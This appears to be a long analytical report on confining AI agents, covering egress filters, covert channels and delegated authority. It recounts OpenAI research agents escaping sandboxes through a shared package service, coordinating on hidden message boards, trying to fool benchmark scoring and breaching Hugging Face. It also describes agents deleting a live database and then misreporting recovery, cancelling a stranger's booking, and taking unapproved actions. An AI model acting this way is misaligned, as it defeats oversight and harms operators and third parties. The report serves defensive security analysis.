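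The proxy worked as designed. It found the destination on its list of allowed destinations and forwarded the request. Anthropic's engineers concluded that they had been wrong to think of a list entry as permission to contact an address. They now describe it as "a capability grant", which covers every function that a program can reach there. One function at this address stored files in the account of whoever's key came with the request.

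Most useful addresses offer functions beyond the one the operator has in mind. A code-hosting site lets visitors publish files as well as download libraries, and agents can use a shared package service to pass messages to each other. The service behind an approved address is therefore another system that reads the agent's output and acts on it.

Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that forwards a request to the API only if it carries the token issued to that machine's session. The engineers put it there because the company's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could presumably get around a proxy inside it. Vercel runs its firewall on the host, where code in the sandbox cannot change it.

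Anthropic owned both the sandbox and the service, so it knew exactly which requests were legitimate. An operator who allows requests to someone else's service has to learn what that service can do. Tuttle describes several ways to allow less access. An operator can allow one storage location instead of a whole cloud network, or only requests with a particular path and method. The operator can also allow package downloads during setup, then block them before the agent's code runs.

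Narrow rules take more work to run. Vercel's firewall normally reads only the destination's name, which a program sends unencrypted when it opens a connection. To check a path or method, the firewall has to decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again. Someone also has to update the rules as the service adds functions. Logs are a poor substitute for narrow rules because, as Anthropic's engineers point out, a successful theft by this route appears only as an authorised request that worked.

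### Filters that fail to enforce their own rules

A filter can also let out something the operator meant to stop. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) described a flaw that the security startup AIR had found in Vercel Sandbox. AIR's researchers made a digital certificate (a file that computers use to prove their identity) that, when sent to an approved server, could make that server contact one run by an attacker. Data could then reach the attacker without the sandbox contacting the attacker's server itself. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. At the time of the report, Vercel had no patch and, according to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman, did not yet know how it would make one.

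In both the Cowork and Vercel cases, an approved server received the agent's request, but only Vercel's rule was broken. Vercel's rule limited data to certain destinations, and the data reached another one. Cowork's rule permitted requests to Anthropic's API, and the files went there. If E(P) is again the set of effects a program can have outside the boundary and I is the set the operator permits, then E(P) ⊆ I was false for Vercel but true for Cowork, where I included a harmful effect. Anthropic's engineers therefore had to change their rule, while Vercel's rule was sound and its engineers have to make the filter enforce it.

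The distinction depends on how precisely the operator has stated what it permits. Someone could argue that when Vercel's customers approved the server, they also approved its contacting other servers on request. Anthropic's new proxy blocks requests that would make the company's servers fetch material from elsewhere, so its engineers treated this as a function to remove from what is permitted.

GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug in Anthropic's sandboxing software that left network limits unenforced if the operator had listed no allowed domains. An operator who left the list empty to block all traffic could therefore have had no network restrictions. BeyondTrust (2026) found that an AWS sandbox mode advertised as "complete isolation" still let programs look up domain names. Those lookups could carry commands in and data out until AWS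 closed the route.

The tenant model covers flaws like these. Operators expect filters to have bugs and already have ways to find and patch them. In August 2026 Vercel announced a $1 million hacking challenge for its sandbox and said that the microVM and the network controls must both hold.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is for every program that reads an agent's output to treat it as hostile, as a browser treats a web page. Cohen and colleagues recommend running an editor's helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. This would have stopped much of what they found in Cursor, but the helpers would lose access to things they sometimes need, such as the developer's login for the company's code server. The makers of many extensions would also have to cooperate, and most designed their software before agents existed.

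Cohen and colleagues also suggest requiring approval whenever an agent changes a file that can trigger a command. This causes less disruption, but somebody has to know which files those are. Cursor's sandbox had path-based rules to protect Git's settings, and the agent got past them because Git does not require its folder to have the usual name. A list of dangerous files, like a list of blocked operations, covers only what its writers remembered to include. Pillar's own product instead records what the agent wrote, which program read it and whether that program then ran something. It needs no list of file names, but a record made after a command has run may come too late to prevent the damage.

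Reviewing an agent's work before use takes people's time, and it helps only if nothing acts on the work before the review. A colleague can stop a bad change before it reaches the production server, but not before an editor extension has acted on it. The developer could first open the work in a plain viewer, with extensions and automatic tasks turned off, but would have to do without those tools during the review. How well people review when an agent produces a lot of work is a separate problem. When the agent writes a report, a reviewer can look up a claimed vulnerability in a public catalogue in a minute or two, but judging whether a proposed fix is safe takes much longer.

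A separate build machine lets a company run an agent's code away from the developer's keys. The company can give each build a fresh virtual machine, withhold credentials and delete the machine afterwards. Cohen and colleagues note that the build also runs somewhere the company can log, unlike a handoff between two programs on a developer's computer. The developer waits longer for results, and the company pays for the extra machines. The company also has to keep the keys for signing and publishing software somewhere else, or the build machine becomes as valuable to an attacker as the developer's computer. The finished program still has to run with real data and real permissions, and any harmful code that the tests and reviewers missed will run with the same access.

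## Tenants that cooperate with each other

An agent's output can also reach other agents, including ones the operator meant to keep apart. Cloud operators have never fully prevented such contact between tenants. They rely on the tenant model's third assumption, that tenants share no purpose and so have little reason to communicate.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. Suppose a customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The program might copy the data into a temporary file or send it to another running program, and an operator can block both routes. Other routes are harder to block because they use something the computer needs for another purpose.

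One of Lampson's examples is the file lock, which stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open and close a file in a pattern. The confined program's owner runs a second program that keeps trying to write to the same file, and each success or failure shows whether the file was open. This lets the two programs exchange ones and zeros, even though the confined program only has permission to read.

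In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov calls a route like this a covert channel, a mechanism that nobody intended for communication. System load and power consumption can serve as covert channels too. A storage channel is simpler because the sender just writes the information where the receiver can read it.

Even a slow channel can be useful. At one bit per second, a 40-character password takes a little over five minutes to send, and some agents run for days. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, so the operator may never find out.

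Lampson also set out conditions a solution would have to meet. One is that if a confined program calls another program the operator doesn't trust, the operator has to confine the called program too. This applies to any service that several agents share.

### Why clouds tolerate unintended channels

Tenants on one machine share its processor, memory and disks, and can use any of these to signal each other. Removing every such channel would mean giving up much of the sharing that makes clouds cheap, so operators concentrate on leaks that one tenant can exploit without the other's cooperation, such as processor flaws that let a tenant read a neighbour's memory.

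A sender and a receiver can communicate through a file lock only if both want to and both use the same code, which strangers seldom do. Two cloud customers who want to talk can also email each other, so a covert channel adds little for them.

If a tenant would use such a channel with probability q, the chance that two unrelated tenants both would is q². When q is 1 in 1,000, that is one pair in a million. Copies of one model have the same training and often similar tasks, so their behavior is correlated. If one copy looks for help and there is a 90% chance that another would respond, the chance that both use the channel is 0.9q, which is 900 times higher for the same q. Agents in a sandbox also tend to have no email or open internet access, so an unintended channel may be the only one available.

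### How OpenAI confined its agents

The fullest record of agents using an unintended channel comes from OpenAI's research systems between May and July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the events. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied some of them on OpenAI's premises and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

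OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Because many tasks required software packages, containers could contact Artifactory, a package service OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies, so the containers didn't need to go online themselves. Many containers used the same Artifactory credential. The agents were therefore separate tenants sharing a service that had internet access, which the agents themselves were not supposed to have.

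Some of the agents also had tasks they could not complete. Some tasks were missing a file by mistake. Others came from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a particular flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target program protects. Some of the flaws cannot be turned into a working attack, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests.

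### The first notes and the June alert

On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open the online files it needed. It tried to get internet access through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database and wrote a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential already let them write to Artifactory, so they did not have to break into anything.

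By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped partly by information from the notes. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at around the same time, but the activity continued. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, faults OpenAI's staff in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* for doing nothing at this point.

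*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. It reports that on June 11 the company began training a new experimental model designed to be highly persistent. This model could also use Artifactory, so it could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. This message board connected agents that had never run at the same time, and OpenAI later concluded that training had reinforced the habit of using such channels.

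On June 26, agents used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

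OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A test of hacking skill produces suspicious traffic by design, so the scanning may have looked like normal test activity. That would not explain the message board, which was not part of the test.

### The July cleanup and the second board

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it offline. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator account the agents had created, along with other evidence that the agents controlled the service. OpenAI shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running on July 6. New research containers no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the functions the agents had exploited. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

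The rebuilt service started without the agents' messages. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that there had been a message board or why it mattered. The responders who had identified the board on June 27 had evidently not told them about it, or had not conveyed its significance. The cleanup dealt with a break-in at one service, but every agent could still reach that service and change what it stored. Evaluations restarted on July 7.

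On July 8, agents got onto the internet through Artifactory again and rebuilt the board, this time by writing messages as folder names. Wijk and colleagues report that creating a folder required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Removing the shared credential therefore did not prevent the second board.

The agent that started the main board discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory about seven hours before it concluded that its task was impossible. By then it had also noticed traces of other agents' downloads there, and it realised that it could put a request for help in a folder name. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many were so terse that an outsider could hardly have followed them, yet other agents often understood them at once, without first agreeing on a code as two strangers would have had to. Wijk and colleagues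 suggest that this is because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing the same or similar tasks.

### What the agents did for each other

About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part. The investigators studied only agents that used the board, so it is unclear whether the others missed it or ignored it.

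Agents looked for help mainly because of unsolved tasks. OpenAI found that these made up 22% of the ExploitGym tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was running no such check. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, came from the agents' efforts to fool the check they expected.

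The agents began to organise their work. One agent with a large budget assigned jobs to hundreds of others, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed conventions for putting a job on hold or vetoing it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys for this.

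Some agents took risks that could only benefit others. Near the end of their budgets, several set up scripts that would report on the scoring software after they had submitted their answers and shut down. A malfunction could have made the agents fail their own tasks, and they would never see the results. Other agents pressed those with little budget left to volunteer for such experiments.

A criminal with 1,000 cloud accounts can also make them work together, but has to write the programs and direct them. Nobody at OpenAI had arranged for these agents to cooperate.

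Their cooperation was flawed. Agents ignored holds, and one gave others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. By July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scoring software. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but they find it hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall.

Copies of a model don't always cooperate, either. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (August 2026) describes Claude agents that stopped each other's processes, disabled rival accounts and built self-replicating malware. Treating agents as untrusted tenants works better when they fight than when they cooperate, because operators designed hard multi-tenancy for tenants that attack each other.

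### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login tokens (14, by OpenAI's count) in a public dataset and posted the tokens on the board.

Early on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal information, including credentials for the company's systems. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

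About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with cheating and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

The agents ran commands in 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Each stage built on something another agent had found, which shows how sharing discoveries makes an escape more likely. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

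### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It could tell that agents had carried out the attack from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (quoted in Scientific American), but it did not know which model the agents ran on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

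OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack while investigating a different attack, which had triggered an alert on July 19. In that attack, agents running a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used the keys to regain administrator access, and agents went on to take control of a cluster of OpenAI's own machines. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them, and its records also contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21, ten weeks after the first note.

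OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that "could" ought to be "should". This objection is fair, at least for June 27, when responders had correctly identified both the message board and the route out.

OpenAI has since changed how it confines research agents:

- It removed Artifactory from the research containers and required every workload there to run in a microVM.
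- It put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk workloads, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they share.
- It expanded the automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- It is writing rules under which unauthorised coordination between agents counts as a reason to escalate.

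OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new rule about pausing may be just as important, since staff received the June alert and let the evaluation continue.

The changes have not closed every route. Green recounts that in September, OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model after an agent used domain-name lookups to contact a chatbot elsewhere.

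### Limits of the two investigations

OpenAI investigated itself, although it had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check key findings. Its technical report focuses on how the incident happened, and the company is still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their account. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or how the behaviour arose in training. They saw only one agent's transcript from before the July cleanup, so they had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI for information about the first board.

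The investigators estimate that their data covers a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main board, but the transcripts were too long for them to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained commands or results that agents had falsified, though the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

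The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of motive, on which the two accounts differ. Both describe agents trying to cheat, but OpenAI describes them trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked.

### Whether it was an ordinary failure of segregation

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI made a familiar mistake when it took a model trained to find flaws and put it in an environment that was not built for hostile code. Horatau notes that every agent could reach one component, which was connected to the internet, and that many agents could log in to it with the same credential. Engineers have long designed sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assuming that someone will eventually break them.

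Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who took a similar view. Ptacek thought that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have done the same, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

Horatau's argument can be tested by asking what would have changed if each agent had had its own package service and its own credential:

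| Failure | With a separate service and credential for each agent |
|---|---|
| Message boards in May and July | Prevented on that service |
| Administrator access in June | Limited to one agent's copy of the service |
| Internet access through the service | Not prevented, because each copy would have the same flaws and connection |
| Decision on June 27 to continue | Not prevented |
| Agents breaking out of their containers on July 9 | Not prevented |
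| Use of Hugging Face users' leaked tokens | Not prevented once an agent was online |
| Agents exchanging files through outside websites | Not prevented once they were online |
| Reuse of leftover keys on July 19 | Prevented if OpenAI deleted each copy after its run |

Giving each agent its own credentials for a service they still shared would have achieved much less, because the July board needed only permission to install packages, which every agent would still have had. Responders could at least have seen which agent had written each message.

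Running tens of thousands of package services would be expensive. A single store that OpenAI fills in advance, with no internet connection, would be cheaper, and it would have closed both the board and the agents' main way out. But its contents must not change when an agent requests something. Before the main board existed, some agents communicated by requesting web pages with invented names, which Artifactory recorded where other agents could see them. As with Lampson's file lock, an agent could send a message through an operation meant for reading.

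Horatau is therefore largely right about this incident. With a fixed store for packages, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July, or at least not as an organised group. But the mistake may not have been obvious, because unrelated companies download software from the same public registries every day, and few worry that their programs will leave notes for each other there. A shared package service becomes much more dangerous when the programs using it have a reason to cooperate.

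### Whether the threat model has to change

OpenAI agrees with Horatau about the remedies, saying that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". But it thinks organisations have to change their threat model, their account of what attackers can do. They should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that attackers' limited attention and difficulty coordinating will slow it down. They should also expect agents to combine weaknesses that look minor individually.

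OpenAI has a reason to prefer this reading, since a new kind of threat is less embarrassing than a badly designed sandbox, but the record supports it. The ability to create a folder in a package store looks harmless, and a reviewer could reasonably have given it a low priority. It became serious because 1,200 agents used it to share credentials and methods. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

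The June alert shows why the threat model matters even when the remedies are old. The responders had the relevant facts, including the existence of the message board. If they had treated contact between isolated agents as a breach in itself, they would have had grounds to stop the evaluation that day, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Instructions that spread between agents

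Green is concerned about agents that different people run for their own purposes. In a passage that Willison quotes, he argues that the incident supplies "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The first half is text that takes over an agent that reads it, and the second is an agent that passes the text on. OpenAI's agents each ran in their own sandbox, but they left instructions in a package store, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Personal agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents.

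Suppose an agent hijacked by such a worm sends the text to m other agents, and each of them obeys it and passes it on with probability s. Each hijacked agent then hijacks m × s others on average, and the worm grows only if that number is above 1. With 50 contacts, s has to be more than 2%. Anthropic's benchmark figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 are below that threshold for one attempt (about 0.1%) and above it after 100 (5–6%). These figures count any successful attack, including ones that would not make the agent forward anything. Sending 100 variations of a message to every contact would also be easy to notice.

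The incident is only partial evidence that a worm could spread among personal agents. OpenAI's agents went looking for messages, had similar tasks and stood to gain from what they read. Nearly all of them ran one experimental model, without the safeguards and instructions that OpenAI gives its products, and OpenAI later found that such instructions had a large effect. Personal agents run a variety of models for people with different aims, so the 90% participation rate in the attack is weak evidence of how many would obey a stranger's email. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown models passing on self-replicating prompt injections, but that nobody had yet seen one spread outside a test.

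If Green is right, though, segregation will help much less than it would have helped OpenAI. OpenAI could remove the package service because its agents had no need to communicate through it. A personal agent has to read and reply to messages from other people, some of whom will have their own agents. Its operator can limit how many people it contacts and require approval before it forwards instructions to someone new. Both measures reduce m without relying on the model to recognise an attack, but they make the agent slower and less useful for correspondence.

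## Harm done with valid credentials

An agent with valid credentials can do serious damage without escaping or getting help from other agents. The tenant model's fourth assumption, that a tenant's credentials give access only to its own things, fails for agents because they own nothing. Every credential an agent holds gives access to something that belongs to its user, the user's employer or a company the user deals with.

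The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group that publishes security guidance, separates containment from authority. Containment determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and authority determines what it may do there. Isolation boundaries and egress allowlists mostly provide containment.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority, the standing permission that Zenla and Huang want to remove, as authority that a program uses without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Most computers control access to files this way. When a program asks to open a file, the operating system checks whether the program's user has permission, but the program never specifies which permission it is relying on.

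This causes trouble when a program works for two parties at once. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, at the computing company Tymshare:

1. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory.
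2. Users could ask the compiler for debugging information, and they chose the name of the file it would go in.
3. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and agreed.
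5. The compiler wrote over the billing records and destroyed them.

The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler did, but Tymshare had given it that right only to keep statistics. Hardy calls the compiler a deputy because it acted with both its own permission and the user's. It was confused because it had no way to specify which permission to use for each file.

Hardy considers and rejects several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could check a list of sensitive files, but someone would have to add each new sensitive file to the list. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

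Hardy's solution is to use capabilities, references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging information would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there.

An agent that reads a stranger's email and then uses its owner's account is also a deputy, but capabilities alone help it less than they help the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which party each write was for and lacked only a way to express it. A model can't reliably separate its owner's request from the stranger's email, so if it holds several capabilities, the email may lead it to use the wrong one. Software outside the model therefore has to decide which capabilities the agent gets for each task.

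Operators often can't be that selective, because most systems attach permissions to user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that gave each running program its own permissions. An agent that a developer starts on their own computer therefore has all of the developer's access unless someone restricts it.

### Three cases without an escape

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building with it. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and according to SaaStr's account had given eleven warnings in capital letters. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it himself.

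The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, since a model produces such explanations after the event. It was able to delete the data because Replit used one database for development and the live app, so the credential the agent needed for its normal work also gave it access to the real records.

A separate development database would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

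Zenla and Huang cite this case to argue for narrow, short-lived credentials, but only narrowing them would have helped. The agent deleted the data during a working session, when a credential that expired at the end of the session would still have been valid.

The agent in the Australian gym case, which became public in August 2026, used only a customer's login. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the case from reporting by the broadcaster ABC. A man named Andrew used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes. The agent found it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the first person's place as a test, which had moved Andrew up to third.

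Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The booking software did not let one customer make a reservation or join a waiting list on behalf of another. It had no such check on cancellations, which is why the agent had been able to remove the stranger.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the cancellation after Andrew's request, but The Next Web places it before. The order affects how much Andrew is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature offered, which is a fair point only if the request came before the cancellation.

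CoSAI uses this case to illustrate its distinction. The agent's permissions limited which functions it could call but not whose reservations it could affect. The agent did not escape from anything, and no isolation boundary would have stopped it. In Hardy's terms, the gym's server was the confused deputy. It had authority over every customer's reservations and used that authority for someone entitled to change only his own.

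An ownership check on cancellations would have stopped the agent, but only the software's provider could add one. Andrew could have put a proxy between his agent and the gym that blocked cancellations of other people's bookings, but someone would have had to write that rule in advance, and a similar one for every other service the agent used. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, recommended that individuals give agents only low-risk tasks and review the agents' actions. It told providers of online services to expect agents to find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale".

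The third case was a test. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. Most of it looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file where the colleague's computer stored AWS keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague started Anthropic's coding agent with this prompt, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general.

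Anthropic's engineers explain that their model's defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. They think a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. They say that either blocking the outgoing request or keeping the key file out of the agent's reach would have worked, whatever the user intended. Keeping the file out of reach seems more reliable, since the Cowork case showed that data can also leave through an approved address.

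Limiting the agent to the employee's own authority would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to read those keys. An agent needs less authority than the person it works for, and how much less depends on the task.

In all three cases, someone other than the agent stood to lose: Lemkin, a stranger at a gym, and Anthropic. Agents break the fourth assumption even in normal operation, because people give them credentials so that they can work on other people's things. Hostile cloud tenants usually have to steal such credentials.

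### Delegation that can only shrink

When someone asks an agent to do something, they lend it part of their authority. CoSAI wants operators to tie everything the agent does to a principal (the party on whose authority it acts), an action, a resource and a condition. If the agent passes work to another agent, the authority it hands over must be no broader than its own.

Suppose a support manager asks an agent to refund a customer $40 for a broken lamp, and the agent asks a second one to look up the delivery:

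| Who acts | Permitted actions | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read and refund | All orders | Up to $500 each |
| First agent, for the manager | Read and refund | Order 1182 | Up to $40, within the hour |
| Second agent, for the first | Read | Order 1182 | Within ten minutes |

If A₀ is the set of things the manager may do and Aₖ is the set after k hand-overs, the rule is:

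Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ, for every hand-over

No chain of agents can then have more authority than the manager had. If a note in the delivery record hijacks the second agent, the attacker can read only one order, and only for ten minutes. If the first agent had passed on its own credential, the attacker could also have issued the refund.

A second limit matters when many people share one powerful agent. The agent should be able to do only what both it and the person asking are permitted to do. Otherwise a junior employee could get the agent to do things the employee isn't permitted to do, just as Tymshare's user did with the compiler.

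In the capability systems that Miller and colleagues describe, a program can pass on only capabilities that it holds, and only to programs it can already contact. If it may need to revoke access later, it can pass on a forwarder instead of the capability itself. The forwarder relays requests until the program switches it off, which cuts off every program that got access through it.

The rule is harder to apply when a task crosses company boundaries. CoSAI says a hand-over should fail if the receiving system cannot express the narrower authority. An operator who followed this strictly could not connect an agent to a service that offers only one all-purpose key.

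Companies also need a common format for recording which user made a request and which agent is acting on it. The main published standard is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued in January 2020, before today's agents existed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how to use it for agents. A gateway, a program that all the agent's requests pass through, exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The service receiving the request allows only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take.

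Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, notes that there is still no standard for carrying the user's identity through a chain of agents. There is also no common format for asking whether a particular tool call is permitted. A paper on agent identity that CoSAI approved in March 2026 calls for every agent to have its own verifiable identity and a record of where its authority came from. OpenAI's research containers, many of which shared one credential, had neither.

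Better identification helps investigators, but it would not have saved the stranger's place at the gym. The booking software already identified the requests as coming from Andrew's account, since it blocked bookings for anyone else, but it did not use that information to restrict his cancellations.

### What narrowing removes and what it leaves

An operations agent might have a database credential that allows 5 actions (read, add, update, delete and restructure) on 40 tables, which makes 200 pairs of an action and a table. To correct the delivery status of an order, the agent needs only 4 of those pairs, because it has to read the orders, customers and shipments tables and update the orders table. A credential limited to those 4 would remove the other 196, or 98% of the total.

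The agent can no longer delete or restructure anything, whether by mistake or because of an injected instruction, but it can still mark a lost parcel as delivered. The correct and incorrect updates are the same action on the same table, so a credential that permits one also permits the other.

Removing 98% of the pairs removes less than 98% of the risk, because an agent spends most of its time on the tables its task involves and will make most of its mistakes there. If 9 out of 10 harmful requests would have used the 4 permitted pairs, narrowing access prevents only 1 in 10. Narrowing should prevent a larger share of the harm from attackers, who tend to want things unrelated to the task.

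The operator can narrow the credential further. If the table holds 50,000 orders and each can have one of 6 statuses, the agent could write 300,000 combinations of order and status. Limiting the agent to one order leaves 6. To allow only the correct status, the operator would have to know it already, and the agent would have nothing left to work out.

A condition can sometimes rule out a few wrong values. For example, the database could reject "delivered" unless the carrier has recorded a delivery. This works only if the agent cannot write to the carrier's records. Somebody also has to think of the rule and keep it up to date, much as Tymshare's engineers had to keep adding to theirs.

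Whether someone can reverse the remaining mistakes matters a great deal. Lemkin got his data back because Replit's system had kept earlier versions. The gym's software had no way to restore a cancelled place, so a single wrong request did small but lasting harm to someone's chance of getting into a class.

### Two designs that narrow authority

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems and can repair them. In an August 2026 article, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe how the company redesigned the agent after a year in production. Podala Narasimha's architecture for agents that do similar work on Kubernetes exists as a detailed plan with sample settings.

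| | Azure SRE Agent | Kubernetes architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Deletions, unapproved network destinations, and real login credentials inside the sandbox | Deletions in production, shutting a service down by reducing it to zero copies, changes to the cluster's own control systems |
| Sends to a person | All other changes to production systems | Direct changes in production, deletions elsewhere, and proposed changes before they take effect |
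| Allows automatically | Reading | Reading, drafting proposals, and most changes in development |
| Evidence | Four incidents from Microsoft's own experience, with no measured rates | The author's own assessment of which layers cover which threats, and four hypothetical scenarios |

None of Microsoft's four incidents involved an attacker. In the first, the agent's GitHub login token expired, so it read the source code of its own harness, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens for later use. In another, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a customer's secret in some code and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.

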